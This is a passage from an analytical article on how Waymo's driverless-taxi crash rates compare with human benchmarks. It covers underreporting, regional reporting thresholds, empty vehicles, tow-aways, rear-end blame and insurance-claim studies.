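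Underreporting is a larger problem for crashes that cause only property damage. Waymo's website attributes two estimates of u to NHTSA, 60% and 69.7%. Correcting for underreporting multiplies the human crash rate by 2.5 with the first estimate and by 3.3 with the second, so the choice changes the benchmark by about a third. Waymo has called its benchmark for any damage or injury the least trustworthy one available. It doesn't adjust its benchmarks for airbag deployments and serious injuries to account for underreporting, which may understate its advantage in those crashes.

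Reporting also differs between places. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's police-reportable crash rate was 76% below the human rate in Phoenix but only 35% below it in San Francisco. Waymo's rates were fairly similar, at 1.10 in Phoenix and 1.56 in San Francisco, while the human rates were much further apart, at 4.63 and 2.40.

San Francisco's drivers had 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, almost the same as Phoenix's 1.33, so they probably aren't twice as good at avoiding crashes. Arizona requires a police report for damage above $300, compared with $1,000 in California, and Waymo notes that police data in California systematically miss crashes without injuries. Waymo's reduction in injury crashes was 81% in Phoenix and 76% in San Francisco, based on only seven and five Waymo crashes, respectively.

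The mileage figures for human drivers have problems too. Phoenix recorded slightly fewer crashes in 2024 than in 2023, but its crash rate rose by 22% because the official mileage fell sharply. Teoh and colleagues suspect a data error or a change in how the state reports mileage. They found that such jumps didn't affect their main conclusions.

Another possible error is to compare crashes with crashed vehicles. A collision between two human-driven cars counts as one crash but two crashed vehicles in national statistics. When a Waymo car collides with a human-driven car, Waymo's fleet has one crashed vehicle. In 2022, the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles. Waymo argues that only the second figure is comparable with its own rate.

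Waymo also adjusts the human benchmarks for location, because its taxis spend more time in dense areas where people crash more often. When it introduced this adjustment in 2024, the benchmarks rose by 18% to 29%. This seems fair, since city-centre taxis face more traffic than suburban cars. But Waymo can't also adjust for time of day, because the mileage data are annual averages.

### Empty cars, tow trucks and average drivers

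A driverless car can travel empty, so fewer people are at risk in a crash. Teoh and colleagues found that 31 of the 64 Waymo cars in police-reportable crashes were empty. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compared the more serious crashes of several driverless fleets with a national sample of human-driven crashes. Someone was injured in 28% of the driverless crashes and 66% of the human-driven ones. When the driverless car had passengers, the share was 44%, so empty cars account for about 42% of the gap.

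Waymo replies that it counts injuries to anyone in the crash, including pedestrians and people in other cars. It adds that its airbags deploy even when the car is empty, and that crashes in which airbags deploy show a similar reduction. This is a good reason to think that empty cars don't explain most of the advantage, and a rough calculation supports this. If Waymo's injury rate rose in the same proportion as Jang's injury share (from 28% to 44%), it would be about 1.04 per million miles, still 72% below the benchmark.

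Tow-aways are a worse measure of severity. Jang found 791 crashes in which only the driverless car needed towing and 159 in which the other vehicle did. Driverless cars are usually the ones hit, often while standing still, so damage alone can't explain this difference. A fleet operator has to recover any car that can't resume driving itself, even if the only damage is to a sensor. When Jang counted every tow-away as a serious crash, the share of crashes while reversing was 10.3 times as high for driverless cars as for human drivers. When Jang counted only tows of the other vehicle, the driverless group had no reversing crashes.

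Teoh and colleagues also caution that a lower crash rate than human drivers doesn't make a driverless car "safe", because the human average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. Waymo says it wants to measure its effect on the roads as they are, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive drivers cover. Both comparisons are useful. The average driver is the right benchmark for estimating how many crashes driverless taxis prevent if they replace ordinary driving, but beating the average doesn't show that a particular crash was hard to avoid.

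The results may not apply to other companies, since Waymo is the only one that publishes enough mileage for this kind of comparison. Both studies also exclude freeways.

### Blame and insurance claims

These rates count crashes regardless of who caused them. A Waymo car that another driver hits at a red light counts the same as one that runs the light and crashes. In 28 of the 64 police-reportable crashes, the Waymo car was standing still beforehand. Removing those crashes would lower Waymo's rate to 0.72, but a fair comparison would also require removing crashes in which the human driver's car had been standing still.

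Rear-end crash data are more informative when they separate cars that hit the vehicle ahead from cars that are hit from behind. In two-vehicle crashes, Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo cars hit the vehicle ahead 91% less often per mile than human-driven cars did, and were hit from behind 40% less often. The first result is based on only two crashes and the second on 13, and the 95% interval for the second just includes no difference.

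Jang's estimate doesn't require mileage data. In every rear-end crash between two human drivers, one vehicle strikes the other, so the ratio of striking to struck vehicles is 1. For driverless cars it was 0.121, or about one strike for every eight times another vehicle hit them. Abrupt braking could lower this ratio by causing more people to hit the car from behind. Teoh and colleagues' results suggest that this isn't the main explanation, since Waymo's cars don't seem to get hit more often per mile than human-driven ones.

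Companies write the crash descriptions, which may affect judgements about blame. Jang used a language model to identify the striking vehicle from these descriptions and compared its answers with the recorded points of contact. The contact data showed the driverless car as the striking vehicle in 26 crashes, but the model's answers matched in only seven. Teoh and colleagues relied on the same kind of description when they judged that Waymo's car was, or may have been, the main contributor in 10 of the 64 crashes. The companies' wording may influence human readers less than it influences the model, but the count of 10 could still be too low.

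Insurance studies count claims instead of crashes. A liability claim is a request for payment from someone who holds the insured driver or company responsible, so claims are closer to a measure of blame than crash counts are. A peer-reviewed study of 3.8 million miles, led by the reinsurer Swiss Re with Waymo staff as co-authors, found 76% fewer property-damage claims than for human drivers and no bodily-injury claims. A later study of 25.3 million miles found 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer bodily-injury claims. Compared only with drivers of newer cars, the reductions were 86% and 90%.

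Counting claims avoids having to judge whether a crash was serious enough to report to the police, but the count depends on whether people ask for money. Someone with a scratched bumper may not bother to claim against a neighbour but may well claim against a large company. In that case, the number of claims would understate Waymo's advantage. A claim also isn't a finding of fault, because people can file one and lose.
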